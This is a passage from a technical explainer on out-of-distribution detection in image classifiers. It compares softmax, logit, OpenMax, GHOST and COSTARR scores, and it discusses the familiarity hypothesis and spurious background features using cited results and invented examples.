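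The last row could come from a dog whose breed looks much like another breed among the classes, so the two breeds share the probability, as with the spaniels in the previous section. The maximum softmax probability ranks this familiar dog below an unknown object with logits of 2, −3.5 and −3.5, while the other two scores rank it well above. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, 2026) cites this effect as a suspected reason why softmax confidence works less well on ImageNet, which has many similar classes.

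### The softmax baseline

Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed the maximum softmax probability as a baseline, claiming only that it ranks images usefully. Their digit classifier's average confidence was 91% on Gaussian noise and 86% on real digits it misclassified. The AUROC for separating noise from real digits was still 0.90, because most real digits scored higher than the noise. A probability of 0.91 from this network therefore does not mean a 91% chance of being right, and a threshold that catches the noise would have to be very close to 1.

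A network could also be more confident on noise than on photographs. One trained on CIFAR-100 had an average confidence of 77% on Gaussian noise and 56% on photographs of scenes, with AUROCs of 0.88 and 0.91 respectively.

Hendrycks and Gimpel also tried a score that measures how far all the probabilities are from an even spread. Its results closely matched those of the maximum probability alone, so the other probabilities seemed to add little. Methods that use the whole pattern usually start from the logits instead. Five years later, *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) still described the maximum-probability baseline as "nontrivial to surpass".

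### OpenMax: comparing the whole pattern with a class average

Bendale and Boult (2015), in *Towards Open Set Deep Networks*, replaced the softmax with a function that can answer "unknown". Their method, OpenMax, works on a network that has already finished training. It compares all the logits of a new image with the logits that are typical of the class the network has chosen. (Bendale and Boult call the logits the penultimate layer because they count the softmax as a layer of its own.)

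The preparation has three steps:

1. For each class, collect the training images that the network labels correctly and average their logits. With ImageNet, this mean activation vector has 1,000 entries.
2. Measure the distance from each of those images to the mean vector of its class. Bendale and Boult combined the ordinary straight-line distance with one based on the angle between the vectors.
3. Fit a Weibull distribution to the 20 largest distances in each class. This is a standard curve from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest or smallest values in a sample.

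The fitted curve turns a distance $d$ into a probability that the image is an outlier for class $k$:

$$P_k(d) = 1 - \exp\left(-\left(\frac{d - \tau_k}{\lambda_k}\right)^{\kappa_k}\right)$$

The fit gives the three constants, which set where the curve starts to rise, how far it stretches and what shape it has. The probability is near 0 at distances that are normal for the class and approaches 1 well beyond them.

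For a new image, OpenMax takes the ten classes with the highest logits and computes an outlier probability for each. It then removes part of each of these logits. The class at rank $i$ loses a share of $\frac{10-i}{10}P_k$, so the winner can lose up to 90% and the tenth class loses nothing. The amounts removed add up to the logit of a new output for "unknown", and the softmax runs over 1,001 values instead of 1,000. OpenMax rejects the image if "unknown" wins or if the winning probability is below a threshold. (The formula printed in the paper would penalise typical images instead of outliers. The version here follows the paper's description in words.)

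An invented example shows the effect. Suppose the classes are hummingbird, bee and truck, and the mean vector for hummingbird is (7, 3, −1), because the flowers in hummingbird photographs usually raise the bee logit too. The table compares a real hummingbird with an artificial pattern that an algorithm evolved to get the label "hummingbird". To keep the arithmetic short, the example adjusts only the winning class, allows its whole logit to be removed, and uses assumed outlier probabilities.

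| | Hummingbird photograph | Evolved pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Logits | 6.5, 3.2, −0.8 | 7, −4, −4 |
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.964 | 0.99997 |
| Energy score | 6.54 | 7.00 |
| Straight-line distance from the mean vector | 0.57 | 7.62 |
| Assumed outlier probability | 0.05 | 0.90 |
| Probability of "hummingbird" after OpenMax | 0.948 | 0.004 |
| Probability of "unknown" after OpenMax | 0.003 | 0.996 |

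The maximum softmax probability, the maximum logit and the energy score all rank the artificial pattern above the real bird. OpenMax rejects the pattern because its bee logit is 7 points lower than expected for a hummingbird.

In Bendale and Boult's example, a photograph of a hammerhead shark also raises the logits for great white sharks, other sharks, whales and large fish, but not those for birds or baseballs. An algorithm that evolves an image to be labelled "hammerhead" need not reproduce this pattern. It may even lower the other logits, since that shrinks the softmax denominator and so raises the probability of "hammerhead". To get past OpenMax, an image needs a high logit for its target and suitable relative values for the 999 other classes.

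Unknown objects that resemble a known class are harder to detect. A shark of a species outside ImageNet raises the logits for much the same related classes as a hammerhead does, perhaps more weakly, so its logits may lie close to the hammerhead mean. This is why OpenMax also keeps an ordinary confidence threshold. Adversarial images are likewise harder to detect when the false label is similar to the true one. OpenMax rejected a hammerhead photograph with tiny pixel changes that made the network label it "scuba diver", but Bendale and Boult expect it to miss a hammerhead altered to be labeled a great white.

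Bendale and Boult tested OpenMax on AlexNet, a network from 2012, using 50,000 ordinary ImageNet images, 15,000 photographs from 360 classes that ImageNet had dropped, and 15,000 of the fooling images made by Nguyen and colleagues. OpenMax handled 3,450 more images correctly than the best softmax threshold did, or 4.3% of the 80,000, and 9,847 more than the plain network, which rejects nothing. Its advantage was clearest on the fooling images. In the examples they give of unknown photographs that OpenMax failed to reject, the objects are close in kind or appearance to a known class.

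OpenMax also rejected some valid photographs. One showed an agama (a lizard) and a jeep. "Jeep" had the highest probability, at 0.26, and the logits matched neither class well. When Bendale and Boult cropped out the two objects, OpenMax accepted each crop with the right label. An unusual pattern across the output neurons can therefore mean that a picture contains two known objects rather than an unknown one.

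### GHOST: adding statistics from the penultimate layer

OpenMax depends on the few training images that lie furthest from their class mean, and some of those may be mislabelled. In *GHOST*, Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues (2025) point out that a single outlier can dominate the Weibull fit. They also object that a developer has to choose a distance measure and the number of distances to fit. They cite a large-scale evaluation in which OpenMax did worse than some simple baselines. Boult is an author of both the OpenMax paper and *GHOST*.

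Their own method uses one logit and all the penultimate activations. In preparation, it records the mean $\mu_{k,j}$ and the standard deviation $\sigma_{k,j}$ of each penultimate neuron $j$ over the correctly classified training images of each class $k$. For a new image with winning class $k$, it computes

$$s = \sum_j \frac{|h_j - \mu_{k,j}|}{\sigma_{k,j}}, \qquad \gamma = \frac{f_k}{s}$$

Each term in the sum is a z-score, the number of standard deviations by which a neuron's activation differs from what is normal for the class. A large total $s$ lowers the final score $\gamma$.

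The two invented photographs from the first section, which both have a hummingbird logit of 7, show what this adds. The means and standard deviations below are also invented. The red-tube neuron varies a lot because only some of the training photographs of hummingbirds include a feeder.

| Penultimate neuron | Mean for hummingbirds | Standard deviation | z-score, feeder only | z-score, bird only |
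|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red tube | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Petal shape | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Beak | 2 | 0.5 | 4 | 0 |
| Wheel | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | | 5 | 1 |

The bird's score stays at 7/1 = 7, and the feeder's drops to 7/5 = 1.4. The feeder's missing beak did not lower its logit, but it does count as a departure from the class.

In a real network, the effect of one missing feature would be much smaller. If the activations follow bell curves, the average z-score of an ordinary image is about 0.8 per neuron, so a thousand neurons add up to about 800. If ten of them respond to beaks and a missing beak raises each of their z-scores to 4, the total rises by only about 4%. GHOST should therefore work best when an unknown object changes many activations at once. Rabinowitz and colleagues show one such case, in which a network gives the label "hammerhead" to a shark from outside its classes,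 and the shark's z-scores are much larger than a real hammerhead's.

They tested whether the activations follow bell curves. In their two main networks, a standard statistical test rejected this assumption for about 3% of the distributions, fewer than the 5% it would reject by chance. In an older network, DenseNet-121, the test rejected it for 8%.

On NINCO, the hand-checked set of images without ImageNet objects, a large vision transformer reached an AUROC of 0.91 with GHOST, 0.83 with the maximum softmax probability and 0.79 with the maximum logit. The FPR95 was 47% with GHOST, 65% with the maximum softmax probability and 62% with the maximum logit.

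Rabinowitz and colleagues also compared individual classes, which earlier evaluations had averaged together. They set one threshold for all classes, which let through 10% of the unknown images, and measured the share of each known class's images that the network both accepted and labelled correctly. They divided the standard deviation of these shares by their mean, so a value of 0 would mean that the share was the same for every class. For the vision transformer on NINCO, the value was 0.21 with GHOST, 0.45 with the maximum softmax probability and 0.50 with the maximum logit. If the mean share were 60%, a value of 0.45 would correspond to a standard deviation of 27 percentage points.

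Some of this variation exists before any threshold is applied, because networks classify some classes more accurately than others. A single softmax threshold widens the gap. Harder classes tend to have lower confidences, so a threshold strict enough to reject unknown objects also rejects many genuine images of those classes. GHOST compares each image with the statistics of its own class, and it better preserved the network's original balance of accuracy across classes as the threshold rose.

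### Which score works best

In *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition*, Wang, Vaze and Han (2024) compared the scores on small and large image sets. The maximum logit and the energy score tended to do best. The researchers suggest this is because both depend on the size of the penultimate activations, which tend to be smaller for unfamiliar images. The table gives the average AUROCs for networks with ordinary training.

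| Test | Maximum softmax probability | Maximum logit | Energy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 network, images from other datasets | 0.934 | 0.944 | 0.945 |
| Small networks, classes left out of training | 0.889 | 0.903 | 0.903 |
| Large-scale, known classes in altered form | 0.755 | 0.779 | 0.781 |
| Large-scale, unknown classes | 0.807 | 0.807 | 0.807 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that scores sensitive to magnitude are more reliable at both scales. But in the large-scale tests, the whole advantage comes from images that are not out-of-class: they show known classes, but have been blurred, drawn in an artistic style or otherwise altered. The three scores tied on images of unknown classes.

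On the larger benchmark, the simple scores worked better without Outlier Exposure, a method that needs outside images for training. On CIFAR-10, this training raised the AUROC of the maximum softmax probability from 0.934 to 0.986. On the larger benchmark, the average AUROC with the maximum logit was 0.827 after ordinary training and 0.789 or 0.715 after Outlier Exposure, depending on which outside images the researchers used. They found that the method worked well when those images resembled the unknown images in the test, but such images are hard to find for a network with many classes.

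A change in training can also remove the advantage of the logits. Mixup, a common technique, trains the network on blends of two images and matching blends of their labels. After Mixup, the average AUROC on images from other datasets was 0.878 for the maximum softmax probability, 0.866 for the maximum logit and 0.835 for the energy score. Wang and colleagues suspect that dividing the label between two classes lowers the largest activations.

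Architecture matters too. Wang et al. and Rabinowitz et al. used the same two sets of unknown ImageNet classes, one less and one more similar to the known classes, so their AUROCs can be compared.

| Network | Score | Less similar classes | More similar classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Maximum softmax probability | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| ResNet-50 | Maximum logit | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Vision transformer | Maximum softmax probability | 0.80 | 0.75 |
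| Vision transformer | Maximum logit | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| Vision transformer | GHOST | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| ConvNeXt V2 | Maximum softmax probability | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| ConvNeXt V2 | Maximum logit | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| ConvNeXt V2 | GHOST | 0.83 | 0.80 |

The maximum softmax probability performed about equally well on all three networks, while the maximum logit did worse on the two newer ones. Both newer networks apply layer normalisation shortly before the output layer, which evens out the size of the activations and may remove part of the signal that the maximum logit relies on. Neither paper tested this explanation.

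The ranking also depends on the measure. On the two newer networks, the maximum logit had a lower AUROC than the maximum softmax probability but a slightly better FPR95 for all four sets of unknown images that Rabinowitz and colleagues report. AUROC averages over all thresholds, while FPR95 uses only the one that accepts 95% of known images, so a developer who must accept that share could reasonably prefer the maximum logit despite its lower AUROC.

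Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier compared a much larger collection of scores on two kinds of network, a convolutional VGG-13 trained from scratch and a vision transformer pretrained on a large general dataset and then fine-tuned. The known classes came from CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, a reduced ImageNet with 200 classes. They sorted the unknown datasets into near, mid and far using distances computed by CLIP, a separate model that relates images to text. For each test, they identified the group of scores that were not statistically distinguishable from the best.

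For both networks, scores based on the softmax probabilities were best at finding mistakes on known classes. For unknown images, the best scores depended on the network. On VGG-13, the energy score and the maximum logit were among the best for near datasets. For mid and far datasets, the leading scores measured how closely the penultimate activations matched a typical member of a class, or how far they lay from the border with another class. On the transformer, two other methods stayed competitive at every distance. One, GradNorm, uses the size of a gradient computed from the softmax output. The other finds the main ways in which penultimate activations vary across the training images, then measures how much of a new image's activations they fail to reproduce.

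Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier attribute the difference to neural collapse, a state that some networks approach late in training. The penultimate activations of each class gather tightly around their mean, the class means spread out evenly, and the output weights of each class line up with its mean. The VGG-13 trained on CIFAR-10 was close to this state, so the correct logit was consistently far above the others for known images. This made the maximum logit and the energy score dependable. The fine-tuned transformer was further from collapse, so its class means were less informative about how it separated the classes. They conclude that performance depends mainly on what the network has learned to represent and less on the formula applied afterwards. Their evidence comes from small images and two architectures, and they did not fully check whether the transformer's pretraining had included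 some of the "unknown" classes.

### What a score cannot identify

None of these scores identifies the evidence behind the label. The invented feeder and bird photographs have the same maximum logit and nearly the same softmax confidence, and the feeder even has a slightly higher energy score, at 7.008 against 7.005. OpenMax gets little more information, because the two photographs' logits differ only for "truck".

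A ResNet-50 has about twice as many penultimate neurons as output neurons, so its output layer maps many different sets of activations to the same logits. A method that uses only the logits therefore cannot recover the activations that produced them. GHOST uses the penultimate activations, and its z-scores identify the neurons that are unusual for the class, but these may not be the neurons that raised the logit. In the feeder photograph, the beak neuron has the largest z-score but contributed nothing to "hummingbird", while the red-tube neuron contributed 6 of the 7 points and has a z-score of only 1.

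## Familiar features in objects from unknown classes

The maximum logit is usually higher for objects from known classes than for objects from unknown ones, even though no output neuron stands for "unknown". The network might detect something new in the image and lower its scores, or it might only detect fewer of the features it learned, so their contributions add up to a lower score. Dietterich and Guyer argued in 2022 that missing features explain most of the effect, and called this the familiarity hypothesis.

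If they are right, an unknown object gets a low logit only when it lacks the features of the known classes, and an object that has those features gets a confident label whatever else it has. The hummingbird hawk-moth, for example, is an insect that hovers in front of flowers and drinks through a long proboscis. In the invented network from the first section, a photograph of this moth could activate the petal neuron at 1 and, because of the proboscis, the beak neuron at 2. The bird photograph produced the same activations, so the network would label the moth "hummingbird" with a confidence of 0.995. A teapot that activated none of the four neurons would leave all three logits at zero and the confidence at 0.33.

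### Unknown objects usually activate fewer neurons

Dietterich and Guyer trained a DenseNet, a type of convolutional network, on six of the ten CIFAR-10 classes and showed it images from all ten. On average, about 10 neurons in the penultimate layer had an activation above 1 for images of the six known classes, compared with about 6 for images of the other four. Images of known classes had the higher count at all but the lowest thresholds. Other researchers had already found that unknown objects tend to produce activations with a smaller norm, or overall size, $\lVert h\rVert = \sqrt{\sum_j h_j^2}$.

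Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu (2021), in *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty*, describe a trained network as a filter. Training favours neurons that respond to whatever distinguishes the trained classes. A picture of something else seldom contains those patterns, or contains them in unusual combinations. Leaving out the bias, the logit of class $k$ is

$$f_k = \lVert w_k\rVert\,\lVert h\rVert\cos\theta_k$$

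where $w_k$ is the list of weights into the output neuron and $\theta_k$ is the angle between that list and the activations. The cosine is high when the activations have much the same proportions as the weights. The norm therefore works like the inverse of a temperature: a smaller norm shrinks the gaps between the logits and lowers the confidence.

In one example, a small network trained on three classes of digits produced norms between 8.1 and 10.0 for six digits and between 1.3 and 3.9 for four pictures of clothing. The reverse test went less well. A network trained on three classes of clothing gave one digit a confidence of 1.0, and the digit's norm (5.8) and largest cosine (0.56) both fell within the ranges of the six training images shown beside it.

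Familiar features may also partly explain confident labels on noise. Pearce and colleagues trained a network on images of digits reduced to 9 by 9 pixels, each black or white, then had it classify about 100 million random patterns. The patterns it classified most confidently were noisy but contained features reminiscent of the training digits.

However, the norm is not always smaller for unknown objects. In *COSTARR*, Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues (2025) discuss PostMax, an earlier method that divides the maximum logit by the norm. Its developers had observed larger norms for unknown images, the opposite of the usual finding. Rabinowitz and colleagues see no consistent pattern, because the typical norm also varies among known classes. A large norm does not contradict the familiarity hypothesis, since it can come from neurons that have little weight for the winning class, so testing the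 hypothesis requires looking at the contributions.

### Which neurons depend on the object

Counting active neurons does not show whether those neurons respond to the object or its surroundings. Dietterich and Guyer therefore used PASCAL VOC, a set of photographs in which people traced the outline of each object. They kept 3,794 pictures with a single object and added about 295,000 ImageNet images of matching classes for training. The network learned eight classes: aeroplane, bicycle, bird, boat, dining table, dog, potted plant and train. Seven others served as unknown classes: bottle, bus, car, cat, motorbike, sofa and television.

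They then blurred the object in each picture and left the background sharp. A neuron whose activation changes must depend at least partly on the object. (The blur keeps the outline, so the test can overlook neurons that respond only to shape.) For neuron $j$ and class $k$, the average change is

$$O_{jk} = \frac{1}{N_k}\sum_{i}\left(h_{ij} - \tilde h_{ij}\right)$$

where the sum runs over the $N_k$ images of the class, and $h_{ij}$ and $\tilde h_{ij}$ are the activations before and after blurring. If $O_{jk}$ is above 0.02, the neuron is a presence feature for that class, because it is more active when the object is visible. If $O_{jk}$ is below −0.02, it is an absence feature, more active when the object is gone. Together with the sign of the weight, this gives four types.

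| Effect of blurring on the neuron | Positive weight to the class | Negative weight to the class |
|---|---|---|
| Activation falls | Positive presence: the logit falls | Negative presence: the logit rises |
| Activation rises | Positive absence: the logit rises | Negative absence: the logit falls |

The softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so the sign of a weight is meaningful only in comparison with the same neuron's weights for the other classes. In this network, each neuron's weights summed to almost zero across the classes, so a negative weight lowered a class's score relative to the others.

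More specifically, the hypothesis implies that an unknown object should lower the logit much as blurring does, mostly through positive presence and negative absence features.

### The least and most familiar unknown images

For each of 857 unknown images, Dietterich and Guyer compared every neuron's contribution with its average contribution on images of the class in question. The difference is the neuron's shortfall:

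$$\delta_{ijk} = \bar c_{jk} - c_{ijk}$$

Image 838 had the lowest maximum logit of them all. Its shortfalls, added up by type, were as follows.

| Type of feature | Shortfall in the logit | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Positive presence | 6.232 | 83% |
| Negative absence | 1.114 | 15% |
| Negative presence | 0.130 | 2% |
| Positive absence | 0.050 | 1% |

Most of the fall comes from features that normally support the label but were weak or missing here. Evidence against the label would mostly have come through negative weights, and the two types with negative weights account for only 1.244 of the total of 7.526. The 0.02 limit excludes some neurons from this total, but setting it to zero did not change Dietterich and Guyer's conclusions.

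The images with the highest logits, at the other end of the ranking, get the confident labels. Their total shortfall from positive presence features is negative, meaning that these features add more to the logit than they do on an average image of the known class. By this measure, the unknown object is more familiar than a typical known one. The most likely candidates are objects similar to the known class, such as a cat labelled "dog" or a motorbike labelled "bicycle", though this is a guess.

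Part of this result is arithmetic, because the shortfalls of all the neurons add up to the average logit minus the image's own logit. An image with an unusually high logit must therefore have a negative total. The empirical part is that positive presence features account for nearly all of the variation from the lowest logits to the highest, while the other three types hardly change. The network has no separate signal that rises when a cat gets the label "dog". In this experiment, the maximum logit separated known from unknown images with an AUROC of only 0.671, and its accuracy closely followed the shortfall in positive presence features.

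### Three predictions

Dietterich and Guyer derived three further predictions from the hypothesis and tested each one.

They expected the maximum logit to beat the Mahalanobis distance. This score measures how far an image's activations lie from the nearest class mean $\mu_k$:

$$(h - \mu_k)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (h - \mu_k)$$

All classes share the matrix $\Sigma$, which describes how the activations vary. The distance therefore weights a neuron the same way for every class, whereas the logit gives it a separate weight for each class. The table shows the AUROCs for unknown classes from the same image sets as the known ones.

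| Known classes | Maximum logit | Maximum softmax probability | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 from CIFAR-10 | 0.883 | 0.878 | 0.597 |
| 10 from CIFAR-100 | 0.757 | 0.726 | 0.540 |
| 6 from ImageNette | 0.814 | 0.784 | 0.454 |
| 1,000 from ImageNet, easier unknowns | 0.818 | 0.785 | 0.635 |
| 1,000 from ImageNet, harder unknowns | 0.732 | 0.718 | 0.515 |

Dietterich and Guyer also expected that hiding part of a known object would make it look unknown. On PASCAL, blurring the known objects but not the unknown ones lowered the AUROC from 0.671 to 0.540, close to chance. Their hypothesis also implies that an unknown object can be missed when it appears beside a known one, because the known object activates all its usual features and the logit stays high. They suggest finding the objects first and scoring each one separately.

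Finally, they predicted that learning extra classes would help, because the network would need more specific features. They trained one network on ten CIFAR-100 classes and another on the same ten plus 80 more, and used only the logits of the original ten in both cases. The extra classes raised the AUROC for ten unknown classes from 0.757 to 0.886. Some neurons also became more specialised. Without the extra classes, all 384 penultimate neurons were active (above a common threshold) on at least 20% of the known images, whereas with them, five were active on fewer than 2%.

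All three predictions held, but the occlusion test is the most specific to the hypothesis. Training on extra classes could help for other reasons. CIFAR-100 contains many groups of related classes, so the 80 extra classes probably included some related to the unknown ten, and the network may have learned features of the unknown objects themselves. However, unknown images still activated fewer neurons than known ones after this training, which favours the familiarity account.

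The result for the Mahalanobis distance depends on the kind of unknown image. Pearce and colleagues estimated the density of the training images in the space of penultimate activations and flagged images that fell in sparse regions. Their density score beat the softmax scores on all five of their datasets. However, their unknown images came from unrelated datasets, and their density estimate allowed groups of images to vary in different ways, which the Mahalanobis distance's shared $\Sigma$ does not allow.

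### Overlap or extrapolation

A classifier can label an unknown image confidently when the image's penultimate activations lie far beyond those of the training images, where the logits keep growing, as they do in Hein and colleagues' theorem about inputs far from the data. It can also do so when the activations lie among those of some class's training images. A density score can detect the unknown image in the first case, but no score that uses only these activations can distinguish it from a known image with the same activations.

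Pearce and colleagues used this difference to estimate how much each cause matters. They trained a ResNet-18 on each of five datasets and took unknown images from the other four. They measured the loss from extrapolation as the gain in AUROC when the density score replaced a softmax score, and the loss from overlap as the remaining gap between the density score's AUROC and a perfect 1.

| Training data | AUROC lost to extrapolation | AUROC lost to overlap |
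|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 0.032 | 0.005 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 0.097 | 0.015 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.023 | 0.068 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.036 | 0.107 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.020 | 0.175 |
| Mean | 0.042 | 0.074 |

(The paper prints 0.7% for overlap on CIFAR-10, but the density score of 89.3% and the mean both require 10.7%.)

On average, overlap caused more of the loss than extrapolation did, and on CIFAR-100 it caused almost nine times as much. On the two simple greyscale datasets, extrapolation caused more. The estimate for extrapolation also includes loss from training images that are truly ambiguous and get low confidence, because fewer unknown images can rank below them. The estimate for overlap assumes that the density score is nearly as good as any such score could be. If a better one exists, some of the loss attributed to overlap has another cause.

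The arrangement of the output weights also affects how well a network separates familiar images from unfamiliar ones. Pearce and colleagues fixed the output weights of a small digit network in several patterns and trained the rest of the network. Accuracy stayed above 99% in every case. The AUROC for distinguishing digits from pictures of clothing was 0.989 when the weight vectors of the three classes pointed evenly in different directions, and between 0.695 and 0.736 for three uneven arrangements. Ordinary training, without fixed output weights, produced a nearly even arrangement and an AUROC of 0.986.

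Networks pre-trained on ImageNet showed almost no overlap, and the density score was nearly perfect. But the unknown images in that test were very different from the known ones. For example, a network trained to classify satellite images was tested on pets.

### The familiarity trap

Unknown classes are harder to tell apart from known ones when they closely resemble them. Networks tend to confuse the two with high confidence, a problem that Lang, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues named the "familiarity trap" in *From Coarse to Fine-Grained Open-Set Recognition* (2024). They note that a mushroom identification app could label a poisonous species outside its training set as an edible one.

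They measured the effect with iNaturalist photographs of 10,000 species. They trained one network on 745 bird species and another on 1,501 insect species. Both networks started from random weights, so they could not have been exposed to the unknown species in earlier training. The researchers graded each unknown species by the number of steps up the taxonomic tree to its nearest common ancestor with a known species. One step means the two species share a genus, and seven steps means the unknown species is a plant or fungus.

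For unknown species one step away, the maximum logit had an AUROC of 0.680 for birds and 0.753 for insects. In almost a third of pairs of one known and one unknown bird, the unknown bird had the higher maximum logit. Detection generally improved with distance, except that plants and fungi were harder to detect than unrelated animals. Lang and colleagues suspect this is because plants often appear in the background of the training photographs.

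For the unknown birds most similar to the known classes, groups of five networks reached an AUROC of 0.701 with the maximum logit and 0.670 with a score based on disagreement between the networks. The distance to the nearest training image reached 0.641. The maximum logit still did better than the distance score on these birds, which agrees with Dietterich and Guyer's results. Networks trained to tell species apart also detected unknown birds better than networks trained only on genera or families, even when the unknown birds were distantly related to the known ones. Finer labels seem to help in the same way as extra classes, by forcing the network to learn more specific features.

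Lang and colleagues suspected that the trap comes from features that related species share. To discourage the use of these features, they added outputs for genus, family and higher groups, and trained the earlier layers so that the species output succeeded and the others failed. The AUROC for the closest unknown species rose from 0.680 to 0.699 for birds and from 0.753 to 0.766 for insects. But the opposite training, which rewarded the network for getting the higher groups right, raised the AUROCs to 0.693 and 0.766. Because the gains were similar, the AUROCs do not show that removing shared features was responsible. The area under the precision-recall curve favoured discouraging shared features more clearly for birds, at 0.691 against 0.659. Discouraging shared features also made more distant species harder to detect.

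*SphOR* (2025) tries to weaken the trap with Mixup and label smoothing, which sets the training target for the correct class slightly below 100%. Mixup had lowered the AUROCs of the logit scores in Wang and colleagues' tests, so its effect may depend on how the rest of the method uses the features. *Known Meets Unknown* (2025) instead measures the uncertainty that appears when the network's parameters change slightly. This measure also fails for unknown objects that closely resemble known ones, which the paper attributes to overlap between the classes themselves.

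### Features the network never learned

The hawk-moth has antennae, unlike a hummingbird, but the activations in the penultimate layer won't reflect this difference if no neuron responds to antennae. Sivaprasad and Fritz (2023), in *Don't Miss Out on Novelty*, argue that missing features like this cause many of the errors in anomaly detection, where a network learns one normal class and has to flag everything else. In their example, the normal class is rockets, and the network accepts aeroplanes as normal because its final activations for them are close to those for rockets.

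Their remedy adds a second score to the usual distance from the training images. It relies on a B-cos network, a design whose whole computation for a given image reduces to a single list of weights, $\theta(x)$. Training pushes these weights to line up with the parts of the input that the network uses. The novelty score is

$$1 - \cos\angle\big(\theta(x),\, x\big)$$

which is high when much of the input $x$ plays no part in the result. For classes that look alike, the researchers computed the score from the activations of a late layer instead of the pixels.

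With dogs as the normal class and wolves as the anomalies, the second score raised accuracy from 0.78 to 0.91. With trucks and pickup trucks, accuracy stayed at 0.83. Sivaprasad and Fritz report up to 40% fewer errors overall, using thresholds chosen with knowledge of the correct answers. The improvement with wolves suggests that a late layer still contained the information that distinguishes them from dogs, and that the distance score did not use it. Detecting a pattern that no layer represents would require the version that works on pixels.

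### Features that the weights ignore

Rabinowitz and colleagues' attenuation hypothesis is that a network may detect the unfamiliar feature but barely use it in its output. To classify known images well, each output neuron needs weights close to zero for the many features that matter only for other classes. An unknown object may activate some of those features strongly, but because the weights are small, they have little effect on the logit. On this view, logit scores therefore depend on whether familiar features are missing.

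Suppose the invented network has a fifth neuron for antennae, with a weight of 1 to "bee" and 0 to the other classes. The moth activates it at 3. The moth's hummingbird logit is still 7, but its bee logit rises to 4.5, which lowers the softmax confidence to 0.92. COSTARR compares the activations and their contributions to the winning class with that class's averages for each. The cosine similarities below use the hummingbird means from the GHOST example and a mean of 0 for antennae.

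| | Bird | Moth |
|---|---|---|
| Hummingbird logit | 7 | 7 |
| Similarity of contributions | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Similarity of activations | 0.83 | 0.50 |
| Similarity of both lists joined together | 0.89 | 0.81 |

The antennae show up only in the activations because they contribute nothing to "hummingbird". COSTARR rescales both the similarity of the joined lists and the winning logit to between 0 and 1, then multiplies the two.

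For one ImageNet class, 40 known images had an average logit of 8.959 in Hiera, a large transformer. The unknown images that Hiera gave the same label with the most confidence averaged 8.143, so the logit barely separated the two groups. The average COSTARR score was 0.647 for the known images and 0.369 for the unknown ones.

Rabinowitz and colleagues removed some parts of the method to find out which ones matter. The table gives results for the hand-checked NINCO images. The measure is the area under a curve that plots the share of known images both accepted and correctly labelled against the share of unknown images accepted.

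| Score | ResNet-50 | Hiera |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum logit | 0.625 | 0.706 |
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.664 | 0.760 |
| Similarity of contributions only | 0.365 | 0.807 |
| Similarity of activations only | 0.681 | 0.809 |
| Similarity of both | 0.690 | 0.809 |
| COSTARR (both, times the logit) | 0.699 | 0.812 |

These results support the method more than the hypothesis behind it. On Hiera, the contributions alone did almost as well as the full score, even though they leave out the ignored features, which have small weights. Most of the gain over the maximum logit must therefore come from comparing the image with the usual pattern of its class. On ResNet-50, the contributions alone did very badly. But the versions without the logit also chose the label by similarity, so wrong labels for known images may explain part of the poor result.

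### Is the information missing or unused?

In all these accounts, an unknown object gets a confident label when it activates enough of the features that support a known class. They differ on where the network loses the information that would expose the error. If no neuron responds to antennae, the moth and the bird have the same penultimate activations, and no score computed from those activations can tell them apart. If a neuron responds to antennae but has no weight to "hummingbird", a better score could separate the two without retraining the network.

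In *Oracle Analysis of Representations for Deep Open Set Detection*, Garrepalli (2022) tests whether a detector fails because of the network's features or because of the score computed from them. Garrepalli trains a second classifier, called an oracle detector, to tell known classes from unknown ones using labelled examples of the network's penultimate activations. If the oracle succeeds, the activations contain the necessary information and the score is at fault, but if it fails, the network has to learn better features. Another oracle retrains the network itself with images of the unknown classes, which shows whether the architecture can learn such features. Both oracles need examples of the unknown classes in advance, so neither is a usable detector.

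Garrepalli found that both the features and the scores could be improved on standard image benchmarks. Li and colleagues are more pessimistic about scores. They argue that being far from the training images in feature space is not the same as belonging to an unknown class, so some errors will remain even with larger models or methods that combine features and logits, such as COSTARR.

Almost any score can detect the many unknown objects with few familiar features, so an average over all unknown images can hide the results on harder images, which matter most. A more decisive experiment would train the oracle on the unknown images with the highest logits, such as the PASCAL images whose supporting features were stronger than on an average known object, and test it on other images of that kind. Success would favour the attenuation hypothesis or another scoring failure, while failure would suggest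 overlap and features the network never learned.

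## Background objects that trigger a class on their own

A classifier could mistake a hawk-moth for a hummingbird because the two share features. Classifiers also label feeders "hummingbird", even though feeders don't look like the bird, because they often appear in photographs of hummingbirds. Neuhaus and colleagues searched all 1,000 ImageNet classes for objects and backgrounds that trigger a class because they often appear with it. They found candidates by analysing the contributions to each class's logit, then tested them on real photographs that show the background object without the class object.

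### From correlated to harmful features

A feature is correlated with a class if it often appears with the class object but also appears without it. Let $C_k$ be the set of all images that contain an object of class $k$, and $S$ the set of all images that contain the feature. If the class is hummingbird and the feature is a feeder, $C_k \cap S$ contains photographs of hummingbirds at feeders, and $S \setminus C_k$ contains photographs of feeders without hummingbirds. Because the second set is not empty, a feeder does not imply a hummingbird.

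A correlated feature becomes spurious when the classifier uses it as evidence for the class. This does not always cause errors, and people also use context to become more certain of what they see. A spurious feature is harmful if it can trigger the label on its own.

About 15% of ImageNet's training photographs of hummingbirds show a feeder, and another 15% show part of one. These feeders appear only in the hummingbird class, so the training loss never penalises a network for counting a feeder towards "hummingbird".

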